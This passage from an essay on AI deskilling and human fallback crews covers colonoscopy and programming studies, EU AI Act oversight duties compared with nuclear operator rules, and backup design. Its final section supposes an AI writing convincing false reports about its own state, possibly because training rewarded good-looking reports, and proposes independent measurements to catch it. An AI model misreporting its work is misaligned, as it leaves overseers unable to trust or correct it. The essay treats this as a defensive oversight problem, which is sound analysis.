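Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this at four Polish centres and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They compared only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk,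 one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not a randomised trial. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

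A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
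|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, and a fall of more than 24% is unlikely. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, although the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

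Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any loss may have worn off. The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback crew, because if the AI failed suddenly, the crew would have been using it the day before. Results from the Norwegian doctors' first few weeks without AI would help settle this.

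AI can also help people learn. In a study of only six doctors, trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than trainees taught without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

In all these studies, the doctors kept performing the procedure themselves. People who only supervise an AI get much less practice, so they could lose more skill than the doctors did.

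### Programmers, students and support staff

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. This group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs most when an AI's code fails.

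Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as high as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

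Trials with students show the same range of effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An AI tutor that gave answers raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss on the exam.

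Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had used the AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had used it to write text lost them.

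The closest example to a real takeover from AI comes from call centres. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour. When the software went down without warning, they were still more productive than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. But these agents handled every conversation themselves while using the assistant, which is much better practice than approving an AI's finished work.

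Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. AI companies' usage data show what people produce with AI but not what they can do without it, and the trials that measure unaided ability are small.

Fan also separates people who already have a skill from people who are still forming it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, holds that a lost skill can in principle be restored fairly simply, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. A new employee who has only ever supervised the AI has no old skill to restore and would need the full training to serve as a fallback.

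### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

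Neither article applies yet. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that make or use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy".

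Even when Article 14 applies, it will leave out much of what the last section described. The high-risk list covers AI in infrastructure, such as electricity, gas or water supply, only where the AI is a safety component. Software maintenance and a retailer's supply planning are not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection.

The table compares the European duties with the American rules for existing power reactors.

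| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NRC, existing power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | People the user organisation considers competent | Individually licensed operators |
| Proof of ability | No set test | Operating test every year, written examination every two years |
| Recent practice | No minimum | 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter, plus requalification |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | Manual scram |
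| Time to act | No set margin | An adequate margin for each credited human action |

A company could probably comply with Article 14 by putting a trained person beside a stop button, even if that person had never done the AI's work. The nuclear rules require operators to show repeatedly, under realistic conditions, that they can do the job. The EU could still move closer to this, because the delay gives its standards committee time to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. Those could include a test in which overseers must notice a fault and stop the system in time.

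Outside nuclear power, US airline regulations require pilots to train in flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand, and in handling the aircraft when its speed readings are unreliable. No comparable general rule appears to require people who supervise AI to practise manual skills.

### Crews that practise without AI

One response is to license and drill human crews for the most important functions that AI runs. The case for doing this soon is that keeping a skill costs a company less than rebuilding it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive.

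Suppose a company has 100 people who can do a job by hand, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave and are not replaced. After seven years it has 48, and after 15 years it has 21. The company may not notice the loss, because the AI keeps doing the work. By the time it needs to train new people, it may have few instructors left.

One lesson from the skill studies is that such crews have to be tested without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their earlier scores had overstated their ability.

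Someone also has to supervise the test, because people may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next run despite stricter warnings. If a company let its fallback staff take the test at home unsupervised, the results might reflect the AI's ability more than the staff's.

Supervised tests may also change how people practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. Users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite contests that ban AI. The contests may select people who practise well, but preparing for a test without AI could give people a reason to keep practising.

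Companies can start with measures much simpler than licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill for infrastructure operators with little money for cybersecurity, and companies could run a day without AI in the same way. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) proposes planting errors in the work of employees who use AI, to see whether the employees catch them. If an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 160 a shift, the reviewer will see a real mistake only about once every six shifts. Planting one error a shift would give the reviewer far more practice and let the company measure how many errors the reviewer misses.

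Drills should work best for the reduced services described in the last section, such as ordering 1,000 essential products by hand. Staff can rehearse that job almost exactly as they would do it, which is impossible for a fault nobody has foreseen.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee the software governments use to make decisions (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). The policies rest on the assumption that people can do this, but he argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. People often defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Overseers also tend to have many cases and little time, according to his comments summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*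 (2025).

The requirement can then do harm. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and the public accepts a system it might otherwise have rejected. Both the agency and the supplier find it easier to avoid responsibility.

Green would make agencies justify using the software at all and show evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it before the agency could go ahead.

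This is a strong objection to Article 14, which requires competent overseers but no evidence that they catch mistakes. It applies much less to nuclear plants, which must already show that their crews can carry out each credited human action in time. Green's standard would not allow a company to count a person as a safeguard against a fraud that takes two seconds.

### Who takes the blame

Giving a person formal control also lets others blame that person when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of the idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human in a highly automated system absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

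Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little training in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. After both accidents, early criticism focused more on the crews than on the people who had designed the equipment and training.

The same thing happened with a self-driving test car. In March 2018 an Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. MIT Technology Review reported that prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability a year later, but that the driver could still be charged. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

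Individual licences could make this problem worse, because a licence is evidence in court that its holder was qualified, even if the job was impossible with the time and information available. But a licence can also protect its holder, because it comes with a record of what the employer did and did not teach. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company would have less to gain from a human scapegoat if it had to show beforehand that its overseers had enough time, trustworthy readings and real authority, and was itself liable when it could not.

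### A second automatic system

Others would rather rely on more automation, because a second system does not get bored or forget its training. It can also act in a fraction of a second and take over all five million of a bank's daily payments. Reactor designers already rely on automatic backups for the fastest actions, as at Oconee.

*Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) applies this argument to telecommunications networks. It proposes "good-actor AI" as the practical remedy for "bad-actor AI", along with standards for redundancy and recovery and a human-controlled kill switch.

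A backup of this kind is less useful if whatever makes the AI fail can also disable the backup. Suppose an AI fails on one day in 1,000, and its automatic backup fails to work one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen on one day in 100,000. But if 5% of the AI's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared cloud service, both happen on about one day in 17,000.

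A human crew that failed one time in 20 but shared none of those causes would leave the function uncovered on one day in 20,000, slightly less often than the much more reliable machine would. Real crews share some causes of failure too, because they may depend on the same network or read the same false data. Two AI models from different companies might also make similar mistakes if they learned from similar data. Simple fixed rules running on separate equipment are a safer backup, though they do less.

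Automatic backups also suit functions that only need to stop safely. A driverless taxi, for example, can pull over when it detects a fault. People are more useful when somebody has to improvise a repair, as at Davis-Besse in 1985.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argues for making it central. It also warns against preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which it considers safer than human drivers. The paper makes a good case for paying for fallbacks, but not for automatically preferring human ones. A rule that kept people in a job only because people had always done it would be hard to defend on these grounds.

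### When the AI is better than its supervisors

An unnecessary scram does little harm, but taking over from a very capable AI can do harm every time, because the person will usually make worse decisions than the AI would have.

Suppose an AI and its supervisor each judge 10,000 payments as honest or fraudulent. The AI gets 1% wrong and the supervisor 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 590 payments, and the AI will be right on 495 of them. A supervisor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would raise the number of errors from 100 to 500.

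The supervisor is still useful for detecting a failure. If a bad update raised the AI's error rate to 20%, the supervisor and the AI would disagree on 23% of payments instead of about 6%. In a random sample of 200 payments, that is 46 disagreements instead of 12, which is easy to notice. The decision to take over should therefore depend on a limit on disagreements, set in advance.

This works only while the supervisor can judge the AI's decisions. If the work becomes too complicated for that, people have to judge them by their results, such as confirmed fraud or customers' complaints, which arrive later.

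A big gap in ability can also make people less confident. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a physicist who works with AI: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Such doubt is reasonable when the AI is usually right, but it will make people slower to act when the AI is wrong.

Practising without AI also becomes riskier for patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If AI caused the whole difference, making these doctors work without it in one in five colonoscopies would mean missing polyps in about 1.5 more of every 100 patients. They could practise on recorded videos instead. The experienced doctors showed no such difference, so their practising without AI would do patients little or no harm.

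A fallback crew does not have to match the AI, as long as it can provide the reduced service that the company has planned.

### When the AI misreports its own state

Nuclear training prepares crews for broken instruments, but not for a plant that produces convincing false reports about its own state. An AI that writes its own logs and explains its own decisions could produce such reports, either by mistake or because its training rewarded reports that looked good. Several of the AI's reports could then agree with one another and all be wrong, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

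The separate displays that the NRC's policy calls for suggest a partial answer. People should judge the AI's work from measurements it cannot alter, such as the level in a tank, the balance at another bank or a count of goods in a warehouse. Drills could include cases where the AI reports no problem and only those measurements reveal one.
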